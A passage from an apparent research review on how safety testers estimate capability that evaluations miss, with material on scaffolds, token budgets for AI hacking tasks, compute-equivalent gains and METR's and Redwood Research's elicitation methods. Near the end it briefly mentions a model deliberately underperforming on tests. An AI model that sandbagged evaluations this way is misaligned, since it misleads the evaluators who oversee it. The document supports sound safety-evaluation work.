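The two studies conflict less than they seem to. METR compared competent scaffolds, neither of which lacked anything essential. Gundlach and colleagues compared the alternatives with one general scaffold, and they note that the gains would have been even larger against a baseline with no tools. Some of their specialised scaffolds may also be tuned so closely to one benchmark that they would help less on others.

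A cost ratio can also be very large when the difference in ability is modest. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending adds 5 points to a score. Matching a scaffold that adds 10 points at no extra cost would then take 100 times the spending. The saving from a given gain in score looks larger when the curve of score against cost is flatter.

### Larger token budgets

AISI has kept the model fixed and varied how many tokens it can use on a task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. Each organization used some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 100 times METR's limit in 2024, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The software condensed earlier work so that the models could keep track of long runs.

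AI agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI could not say exactly how much of this was due to the scaffold and how much to the model, and its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

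A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100. A tester has to pay for many tasks and several repeats of each, but an attacker with one target may need only a few runs. A tester who saves money by setting a low token limit could therefore miss an ability that an attacker could afford to use.

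AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern in longer attacks. It tested seven models on two simulated targets, a company network that took 32 steps to break into fully and an industrial control system that took seven. Performance rose log-linearly with inference compute, and AISI saw no plateau.

Later work by AISI expresses the effect in task length. Its time horizon for hacking requires the model to succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of frontier models from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

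The horizon grows this much because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest ones first. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The relation between tokens and time horizon does not seem to hold everywhere. In AISI's frontier results, 20 times the tokens gave 7 times the horizon. If the relation is a power law, four times the tokens should make the horizon about 2.5 times as long. But when METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary horizon barely changed.

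METR's lower token limit may have been enough for most of its tasks. On two sets of programming tasks, AISI found that performance rose by about 25% when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so much of the benefit in software work may come below METR's lower limit. AISI also suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit. This can't fully explain the difference between fields, since agents can usually test software too. Until someone runs METR's and AISI's tasks with the same models and budgets, testers should measure the effect of tokens in the field they are studying instead of using a rate measured in another.

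### The same model on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent differences come from running ARC-AGI-3 with its standard harness and with an adapted one that preserves a model's reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model to score 100%, using the adapted harness. It scored 70.3% with the standard one. The table shows this result beside two others, and for GPT-6 Astra it gives the best score at any effort setting.

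| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Gemini 4 Argon scores far below GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness, but the two are almost equal with the adapted harness. Faisal gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest standard score, 81.2%, so the ranking of the leading models depends on the harness.

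None of these differences can be converted into a meaningful compute multiple, because the adapted scores are at or near 100%, and on an S-shaped curve no finite amount of compute corresponds to 100%. The 29.7-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore a minimum, and the smaller gap for the newer model does not show that its harness matters less.

ARC Prize also varied GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted harness, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. In the standard harness, it mainly lacked memory of its earlier work, and extra reasoning made up for only part of that. Even when scores are still rising with reasoning effort, a bigger budget may not be the best way to recover capability that a test has missed.

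Fixing one obvious problem does not close the gap either. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 38.3% by changing two settings. In the same month, July 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reported 95.35% for the same model. The paper's harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

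Part of that score reflects extra attempts. Zeng and colleagues ran each game once, used a higher effort setting to rerun any that scored below 80, and kept the better result. They also used public games, which anyone can study while building a harness. Even so, a 57-point lead can't confidently be attributed to second attempts alone. An outside team with a different approach got far more out of the model than OpenAI did, even though OpenAI knew it well.

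### When nobody knows the training compute

Developers do not publish the training compute of most of these recent models, so testers cannot apply the method behind METR's 2024 result to them. Testers can instead compare the gain from elicitation with some other measure of progress between models, though each of the usual measures relies on its own assumptions.

| Unit | Calculation | Main assumptions |
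|---|---|---|
| Model generations | Gain from elicitation divided by the gain from one named model to the next | The two models make a sensible yardstick, and both had equally good elicitation |
| Capability-index points | Index value that matches the enhanced score, minus the value that matches the original score | The enhancement helps on many kinds of task, as a better model would |
| Task-length doublings | log₂ of the new time horizon divided by the old one | The time a person needs is a fair measure of difficulty for an AI model |
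| Months of frontier progress | Number of doublings multiplied by the months each doubling takes | Progress is steady, and the trend comes from the same kind of task and set-up |

Model generations are the easiest unit to understand. METR's improvement to GPT-4 was worth 8/26, or about 0.3, of the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But companies decide what to call a new generation, and the steps vary greatly in size. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 7.6 points, so the adapted harness was worth almost four steps of that size for the newer model. These steps are much smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so adding the two kinds together would make no sense. Anyone who reports a figure in generations should state which pair of models it is based on.

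A capability index, such as Epoch AI's, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale and depends less on one company's choice of names. But a tester who converts a gain on one benchmark into index points treats it as a gain in general ability. The ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, helps a model remember a long game but would do little for separate multiple-choice questions. An index is better suited to an enhancement that the tester has tried on most of the index's benchmarks.

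Task-length doublings work well for agents because a time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, although measuring it still requires long enough tasks. In AISI's results, when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the frontier time horizon for hacking rose from about 2 hours to 14. That is a factor of 7, or about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8).

To convert this into months, the tester needs a rate of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the frontier horizon, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend held, 2.8 doublings would take about 13 months, after which models tested with the small budget would match what current models can do with the large one.

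The number of months depends heavily on the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling every 8 months, which would make the same gap worth about 22 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. If progress has sped up, the same gap in ability is worth fewer than 13 months.

The gap in months also depends on the token budget used to measure the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the slower trend is a doubling every 4.7 months, the faster one is a doubling about every 2.9 months. A tester who has used the small budget and wants to correct the result needs the slower trend, which gives a gap of 13 months. The faster trend gives about 8 months, which is how long ago a frontier model with the large budget would have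 had a 2-hour horizon. The two gaps differ in the same way as extra compute needed and compute saved.

These rates apply only to hacking. If a better scaffold doubled a model's horizon on METR's software tasks, we couldn't equate that gain with 4.7 months of progress without checking how fast horizons grow on those tasks. Progress over a given number of months comes from better algorithms and post-training as well as more training compute, so months can't be converted directly into a multiple of physical compute.

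Months of progress can refer to price instead of ability. Gundlach and colleagues equate the hundredfold saving from the best change of scaffold with roughly two years of progress, because the price of running models typically falls about tenfold a year for the same performance. A user would have to wait that long for the same result to become equally cheap, but this does not mean that the scaffold gives a model the abilities of one released two years later. The saving may still matter to a safety test, because someone who pays a hundredth as much per attempt can make a hundred times as many attempts on the same budget.

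## How to check an estimate for errors

An estimate of compute-equivalent gain can be badly wrong even when every score is accurate, because the plain models used for comparison may be unsuitable. Readers can often spot this from the scores, model sizes and amounts of training text that a paper reports.

### A baseline that barely improves with compute

The log-linear formula divides the points an enhancement adds by the points each tenfold increase in compute adds, then raises 10 to that power. The gain therefore becomes very large when extra compute adds few points. Suppose an enhancement adds 13 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, the gain is 10^(13/8), or about 42. If it adds only 4, the gain is 10^(13/4), or about 1,800, even though the enhancement is no more useful.

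Davidson and colleagues got results like this for Minerva, a set of PaLM models trained further on cleaned mathematics and science text. The table lists their fitted gains next to the gains that a direct comparison with the largest plain PaLM model supports.

| Benchmark | Direct comparison, cleaned data | Fitted gain, cleaned data | Fitted gain, with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | above 67 | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
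| OCWCourses | above 67 | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | below 9 | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | below 9 | 5 | 12 |

The largest PaLM model used only 67 times as much training compute as the smallest. A 1.2-million-fold gain therefore extends the fitted line more than three times as far as the data on a log scale. Adding a majority vote multiplied the fitted gain by about 700 on MATH but by only 1.2 on GSM8K. Plain PaLM's MATH scores barely rose with model size, so even a moderate improvement converts to an enormous amount of compute, although the vote was not hundreds of times more useful on these harder problems.

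Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high, but their summary table still lists cleaned data combined with voting as above 2,000 on the two mathematics benchmarks. The direct comparison supports only "above 67".

A nearly flat baseline inflates the estimate. The warning sign is a gain far larger than the range of compute that the plain models cover. In that case, it is safer to report the lower bound from a direct comparison, along with the score improvement in points. A tester who still wants a point estimate can repeat the calculation with slightly steeper and slightly flatter baselines. If the gain changes by orders of magnitude, the benchmark cannot support a point estimate.

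### Comparison models with too little training text

The definition of the gain assumes compute-optimal training, but many models in the 2023 survey were trained on far too little text for their size. All the PaLM models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens. Davidson and colleagues apply a rule of thumb to GPT-4 that puts the optimal number of tokens at about twice the square root of the training compute in FLOP. For the largest PaLM model, this gives about 3.2 trillion tokens, four times what it was trained on. The 62-billion-parameter model was much closer to its optimum of 1.1 trillion.

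A direct comparison gives a true lower bound only if the larger model made good use of its compute. A smaller model trained on more text could have matched the largest PaLM for less compute, so the gain of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high. The largest GPT-3 model was also trained on too little text, 300 billion tokens instead of about 1.1 trillion. This affects many entries in the survey, including the figure of "above 26" for verifiers.

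The error reverses when the small model was trained on more text than the rule recommends and the large one on the recommended amount. Developers now often train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, so gains measured on them may be too low. Comparing each model's token count with the rule reveals either problem.

Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for chain of thought using data from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). They expected its models to be less undertrained than PaLM because the paper came out well after researchers had corrected the scaling rule. For each of eight datasets, they drew a line through the scores of models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the datasets.

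On the eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the estimated gain was 0.05, equivalent to removing 95% of the training compute. Without chain of thought, the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one, so the baseline sloped downwards and reached the improved score only at a much smaller model size. When an enhancement improves the score but its estimated gain is below 1, the baseline always slopes downwards, and the only remedy is to discard the figure.

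Better training cannot explain all of the lower estimates. Apart from Aqua, the datasets involve less mathematics than those on which chain of thought did best with PaLM. Davidson and colleagues also had to assume that both models learned from the same number of tokens. If the amount of text instead grew in proportion to model size, training compute grew with the square of model size, and the seven gains become 1.4 to 4, which is still well below 9.

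### Gains that change with scale

An enhancement may help large models more or less than small ones, so a gain measured at one size can be too high or too low for another. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale used in the original paper and avoided extending it to larger models.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how this can affect a developer's own measurements. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain from better methods appears to be about 3.3. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. The rest of the apparent gain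 arises only because the company used more compute in 2026.

For elicitation, what matters is the scale of the model under test. In Fang and colleagues' results, the gain from retrieval fell from the second model onwards. If it kept falling at the same rate, retrieval would stop helping at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Extending the trend that far is a guess, as is applying their average gain of about 5 to a frontier model.

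A tester can check whether the gain varies with model size by calculating it for at least two sizes. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, it is best to use the figure from the model closest in size to the target and state whether the gain rises or falls with size.

### Models from different families

When the small enhanced model and the large plain one come from different families, the estimated gain also includes the effects of every other difference between them. For example, the survey compares ChatGPT with Orca, which was built on Meta's LLaMA.

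These differences can be larger than the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found that better data was worth 12 times the compute and better methods 3.7 times. If the two multiply, a plain 2025 model could match a plain 2019 model trained with about 44 times its compute. Patel and Han used very small models and fairly easy tests, so the factor may differ for large models. But if an estimate compares a recent enhanced model with an old plain one, it could include years of pre-training progress in the enhancement's gain. If the plain model is newer, the estimate will be too low.

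Two developers' models may also improve at different rates in the same year. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong notes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A curve fitted to one company's models during that period could be seriously wrong for the other's.

The small and large models should ideally come from the same family. If that is impossible, the tester should at least run the small model without the enhancement. If it already scores about as well as the large model, the comparison provides almost no evidence about the enhancement's effect.

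### Benchmarks chosen to flatter the method

Researchers who introduce a technique want it to look good, so they may report the benchmarks and metrics on which it does best. Davidson and colleagues add that researchers are more likely to compare a technique with a larger model when the comparison is favourable. Their survey could calculate gains only from papers that made this comparison, so this selection would have inflated its estimated gains even if every author reported honestly.

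The survey's method adds another round of selection for large gains. When a benchmark had several pairs of models to compare, the survey kept the highest ratio, and its summary often leads with the benchmark that showed the largest gain. For retrieval, that gain was "above 43", but the geometric mean (the natural average for multiples) of the best results on all four text collections is about 5.

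Suppose a technique typically gives a gain of 3, but results on individual benchmarks are commonly a factor of three higher or lower. The best result from five benchmarks will then usually be a gain of around 10.

Selection is hard to detect from a single paper. One clue is a narrow, unexplained choice of benchmarks, and another is a technique that does much worse when other people test it. Choosing the benchmarks in advance solves the problem for new experiments. For published ones, a reader can average over every benchmark in the paper, counting those with no improvement as a gain of 1.

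### Contaminated and saturated tests

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training, or can find them while it works. The direction of the error depends on which model benefits. If the larger plain models have memorised more of the answers, the scaling curve is too steep and the enhancement looks too weak. If the answers are in the enhancement's fine-tuning data or on a website that its search tool can reach, the enhancement looks too strong. Private or newly written tasks are the best remedy, since the gain will usually change on questions written after the models were trained. Removing copies of the questions from the search results only reduces contamination through the search tool.

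Saturation usually makes an enhancement look too weak, since a score near the ceiling has little room to rise. Converting percentages to log-odds helps, but the tester has to know where the ceiling is. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, log-odds rise by 1.1 with each tenfold increase in compute. If the maximum score is 100%, a rise from 90% to 94% is equivalent to using about 3 times as much compute. If faulty questions lower the maximum to 96%, the same rise is equivalent to about 11 times as much, because it covers two-thirds of the remaining distance to the maximum instead of two-fifths.

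If several strong models score just below 100% and fail the same few questions, that suggests a ceiling of this kind. The tester can read those questions and remove the faulty ones, or move to a harder test, though harder tests are becoming difficult to find. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

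Time horizons avoid the ceiling, but they can have flat stretches too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

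### Tasks that no plain model can attempt

If plain models cannot do a task at any size, no compute multiple is valid. A few lucky guesses by the larger models can hide this by giving the curve a slight slope, which makes the estimated gain very large but finite. A tester can check for this by reading the plain models' answers to see whether any came from doing the task rather than guessing.

Davidson and colleagues suggest finding more benchmarks on which both plain models and agents can compete, such as HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks. But they expect this to work in only a few fields, and a gain on HumanEval shows little about how much an agent helps on tasks that require tools. In other fields, the tester can use a simple agent as the baseline or report the gap in another unit, such as task length.

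### Better models with less training compute

All these checks assume that training compute is a reasonable stand-in for capability. This assumption was easier to defend when developers spent most of their compute on pre-training and each new model used much more than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

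Epoch AI explains this with round numbers. Until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so a model like GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar overall performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Total spending on research may still have risen, because the cost of the final run excludes the experiments that led to it.

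A line through GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would slope downwards, as it did on Aqua, and would give absurd gains. Leaving GPT-5 out does not help, because the remaining leading models cover too narrow a range of training compute. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over such a small range, differences in data and post-training can easily outweigh the effect of compute.

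It is also unclear which compute to count. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, some of the large model's training compute could count toward the small model's. Leaving it out makes the small model's compute look low and its gain look large. This affects Orca, which learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The safest course is to fit the curve only to models without reasoning training, count only their pre-training compute, and report both choices.

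### When the scaling curve is out of date

OpenAI's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text, has also begun to fall faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss, also called log-perplexity, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

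The cause of the break is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, the small test sample, and Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last.

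METR's trend relates loss to release dates rather than training compute, so it does not prove that the relation between compute and performance has changed. If all of the improvement came from larger training runs, an old scaling curve might still work. But if some of it came from better methods, as gw suggests, newer models will perform better than an older curve predicts for their compute.

An example with invented figures shows what would go wrong. Suppose that in an older family each tenfold increase in compute added 10 points, and a plain model with 10²⁵ FLOP scored 50%. A newer plain model with the same compute scores 60% because of better pre-training, and better elicitation raises its score to 65%. The old curve reaches 65% at about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 32 times the compute used. But the 5 points from elicitation are worth only a factor of 3.2, and the remaining factor of 10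 came from pre-training.

A tester can catch this by checking whether the new model's plain score lies on the old curve. If it doesn't, the tester can look up both scores on the curve and divide the second compute figure by the first. Here, 60% corresponds to 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives the correct gain of 3.2. This method does not correct for a change in slope. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points in the newer family, the same 5 points equal a gain of only 1.8.

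Loss cannot replace compute as the unit for measuring an elicitation gap, even though it reflects improvements in pre-training methods and data. A base model's loss stays the same whatever scaffold or prompt someone later uses, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning either. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

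Other evidence also shows capability and loss moving separately. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in those years must have come from post-training and reasoning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the recent break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

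### Changes that may not be gains in efficiency

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that some important changes are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", including training on human feedback, reasoning training, the ability to handle images, and tools and interfaces. Byrnes describes the post as a quick piece by a non-expert, but the distinction is useful.

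The objection is strongest for images and tools. A model that accepts only text cannot read a photograph, however much text it is trained on. The objection also applies to some extent to training on human feedback. InstructGPT showed a very large gain when people rated its outputs but none on many standard benchmarks, so the estimate depends mostly on which test is used.

Plain models, like those given reasoning training, get better at difficult science questions as their training compute grows. A tester can therefore estimate how much more compute a plain model would have needed to match the reasoning model on those questions. The result applies only to that test, and treating it as a general property of reasoning training is misleading.

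Byrnes also warns about double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity that it can use falls from 60% to 40%, until its engineers restore it to 60%. Someone might record the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain from better software and then multiply it by the growth in the number of chips. But if they calculated that growth assuming 60% use throughout, they have already counted the recovery. Estimates of effective compute that multiply hardware, methods and elicitation can contain the same error, which always makes them too high.

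### Whether many noisy estimates can be trusted together

Davidson and colleagues accept that their individual estimates are unreliable, but argue that experiments can identify the most misleading cases and that many uncertain estimates can still be informative when taken together. They conclude that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much pre-training compute.

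Averaging reduces random errors, such as those from small test sets, because some estimates will be too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce errors that all point the same way. If every paper reports the best of five benchmarks for a technique with a typical gain of 3, averaging a hundred such papers still gives about 10. Flat baselines and undertrained GPT-3 and PaLM models also push the survey's figures up. The survey gives only lower bounds for many entries and uses the strongest available baseline, which pushes its figures down, but there is no reason to expect the two sets of errors to cancel.

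Chain of thought offers a partial test for selection bias, because the survey has estimates from two papers with different aims. The paper that introduced the technique gave gains of about 9 or more on several benchmarks. Lanham and colleagues were studying whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, so they had less reason to choose tests that made the technique look powerful. Their data gave a median gain of 1.4 on the seven usable datasets. The difference is about what we would expect from selection bias, though undertraining and the type of task probably explain part of it.

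Selection bias therefore makes the survey's figures an unreliable guide to the typical gain, which is probably lower than the range of 5 to 30 suggests. The bias matters much less for the claim that large gains are possible with little extra compute. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on arithmetic problems by too wide a margin for undertraining alone to explain plausibly.

Some selection is appropriate in safety testing, because an attacker will try several techniques and keep the one that works best. A tester should therefore care more about the best technique than the average one. But the attacker cannot choose the task in the same way. A technique that produces a large gain only on school mathematics does not help someone break into a network. When estimating hacking ability, a tester can reasonably use the highest gain among techniques tried on hacking tasks, but not the highest gain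 among unrelated benchmarks.

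## Estimating how much a test has missed

Even a sound estimate of the reachable gain cannot correct a test result until the tester takes out the part that the test already captured. For multiples of training compute measured from the same baseline, this means dividing:

remaining gap = total reachable gain ÷ gain captured by the test

Suppose the best combination of tools, fine-tuning and scaffolding would improve a bare model as much as training it with 100 times the compute. The testers gave the model some tools and fine-tuning, which together were equivalent to 20 times the compute. The remaining gap is 100 ÷ 20 = 5 times the compute. A developer who applied the full factor of 100 to the test result would count the testers' tools and fine-tuning twice, and would plan for a model as strong as one trained with 20 × 100 = 2,000 times the compute.

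Both gains must be measured from the same starting model. Suppose the gain of 100 is measured from a model that has only had pre-training, but the testers measured their gain of 20 from a released version that follows instructions. If the developer's instruction training had a gain of 4, the test's total gain over the pre-trained model is 4 × 20 = 80, and the remaining gap is 100 / 80 = 1.25.

*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM* (2025) provides a real example, though it measures success rates instead of compute. With a basic prompt, 15.7% of a model's answers were chemically valid. A better prompt raised this to 50.3%, fine-tuning raised it to 72.1%, and the two together raised it to 97.4%. With the basic prompt, fine-tuning multiplied the success rate by 4.6. A tester who applied that factor to a model already using the better prompt would predict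 an impossible success rate of 231%. The two improvements together multiplied the success rate by 6.2, and the better prompt alone multiplied it by 3.2, so fine-tuning the well-prompted model multiplied its success rate by 6.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.9.

The same mistake is harder to notice when the result is not absurd. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists three scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified: 52.8% in a minimal scaffold, 63.2% in one with more tools, and 63.7% in Anthropic's own. A tester who used the minimal scaffold would gain 10.9 points by switching to Anthropic's, but a tester who used the one with more tools would gain only half a point.

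### Gains that training has already captured

The model may already have part of the captured gain before the tester starts. This seems true of the elaborate harnesses for machine-learning work in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, where a search program beat a plain coding agent only with the smaller model, Gemma 4 31B. Adding the gain from such a program to a strong coding agent's test result would probably count twice something the agent already has from its developer's training.

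Training can similarly absorb some of a prompt's benefit. *PATS* (2026) trained a small model with written advice in its prompt, then measured how much the advice still helped it predict the actions in successful runs. After 50 training steps, that benefit had fallen by 38.3%. Most of it remained, so it would also have been wrong to assume that training had captured all of it.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* found a limit to this absorption. Models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size still performed worse than it did. Larger models, longer reasoning or a simpler scaffold narrowed the difference and sometimes closed it. Adding a technique to the tested set-up and rerunning the test is the surest way to find out how much of its gain remains.

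### Who might improve the model

To estimate the reachable gain, testers first have to choose an actor with a certain kind of access and limited time and money.

| Actor | Access | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| User of an online service | Prompts, tools, scaffolding and sometimes limited fine-tuning | The developer can watch for misuse and cut off access |
| Developer | Weights, training data and unpublished methods | Budget, and the time until the next test |
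| Thief of the weights | Weights and any training the thief can afford | Skill, hardware and money |
| Everyone, after an open release | Weights and all published methods | No fixed limit on people or time |

The developer belongs in the table because a company may keep improving a model between rounds of testing, as METR (2024) points out in its report on GPT-4. The company's staff could take the model past a dangerous level without anyone stealing it.

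The estimate also needs a limit on spending. Eli and Joel count only techniques that use up to 10% of the original training compute and up to 100 times the usual inference compute. They call these limits arbitrary and say that the right one for inference depends on the threat. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) sets the inference budget to at least twice what it would cost to have a person do the task.

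METR also adjusts the score for a stated period of further work, such as "n months of elicitation effort", and for what the developer plans to do next. A developer that only stores a model has to consider theft, while one that publishes the weights has to consider all the fine-tuning that outsiders might do. Testers can estimate what ten engineers with stolen weights and $1 million could do in six months, but they can't give a useful estimate if the people, resources and time are left unspecified.

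### Could another team do better?

METR's elicitation guidelines aim to measure what a moderate effort could reach without making the testers do all of the work. Testers start with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and working as an agent, and choose the best version of the model and scaffold they have. They then run practice tasks, read the failures and sort them into three kinds:

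- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model may refuse for ethical reasons, or the software may cut off part of the instructions.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix that might do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes.

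Testers try to fix all three kinds of failure (real, spurious and tradeoffs) on the practice tasks. They can stop once they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the five most important if new causes keep appearing. In the final test, they either fix any remaining spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. Real failures still count as failures, and so do tradeoffs if the testers made a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks. Counting easily fixed failures as successes raises the gain the test captures, which leaves less to estimate.

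METR judges whether testers have done enough by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. It accepts that a team trying 100 strategies might find one that produces a large improvement within a week. Testers only have to declare that they know of no approach that would reliably produce such an improvement in that time. METR suggests checking this declaration by having a second team try to improve the score, and by later comparing the model's actual performance with the forecast.

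METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and it calls them informed guesses. The standard is practical, but it leaves out the discoveries that many independent users are likely to make, such as the outside team's harness for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) fixed one easy failure on the same benchmark by changing only the instruction about when a general-purpose agent should hand back control. Average scores rose with both models tested. In the strongest configuration, an agent designed for the benchmark still led by about seven points. Adding a script to manage game resets recovered between a third and three-fifths of the benchmark-specific agent's lead, depending on the configuration. A tester who stopped after changing the instruction would have missed this further improvement, which took only some ordinary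 programming.

Choosing the best scaffold on practice tasks can also fail if those tasks are too easy. The 28-point scaffold effect on GAIA mentioned earlier came from the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 did worst with the simple ReAct scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the three scaffolds scored within 3 points of one another on the easier questions. Both results exclude runs spoiled by a software fault. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so the structure of the scaffolds may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who chose a scaffold based on the easier questions could have picked the worst one for the harder questions.

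### Using a stronger team as a stand-in

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers the attacker's abilities instead of the model's failures. The developer has the model tested by a "bounding adversary", a team at least as capable as the attackers it represents. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. If the contractors cannot make the model do something dangerous, the lone terrorists probably cannot either, and the remaining gap for that group is close to 1.

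The comparison between testers and attackers has to cover access and money as well as skill. A team that can only write prompts cannot represent an attacker who has stolen the weights and can fine-tune them. Contractors running a test may be more capable than a lone terrorist but still less capable than a state.

The method also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay the same, although fine-tuning and scaffolding methods keep improving. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the test at intervals. The testers can read the same new research as the attackers, so they should keep up with them. Repeating the test works as long as the developer keeps the model secure on its own servers and can restrict it if a new test goes badly.

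Open release removes that protection. No developer can hire a team that matches "the entirety of the ML research community", and none can recall weights already downloaded. The developer of an open model therefore has to forecast the best result anyone will reach, not just compare two groups of people.

Redwood Research treats deliberate underperformance by the model as a separate problem, which a strong team of testers does not settle.

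### How gains combine

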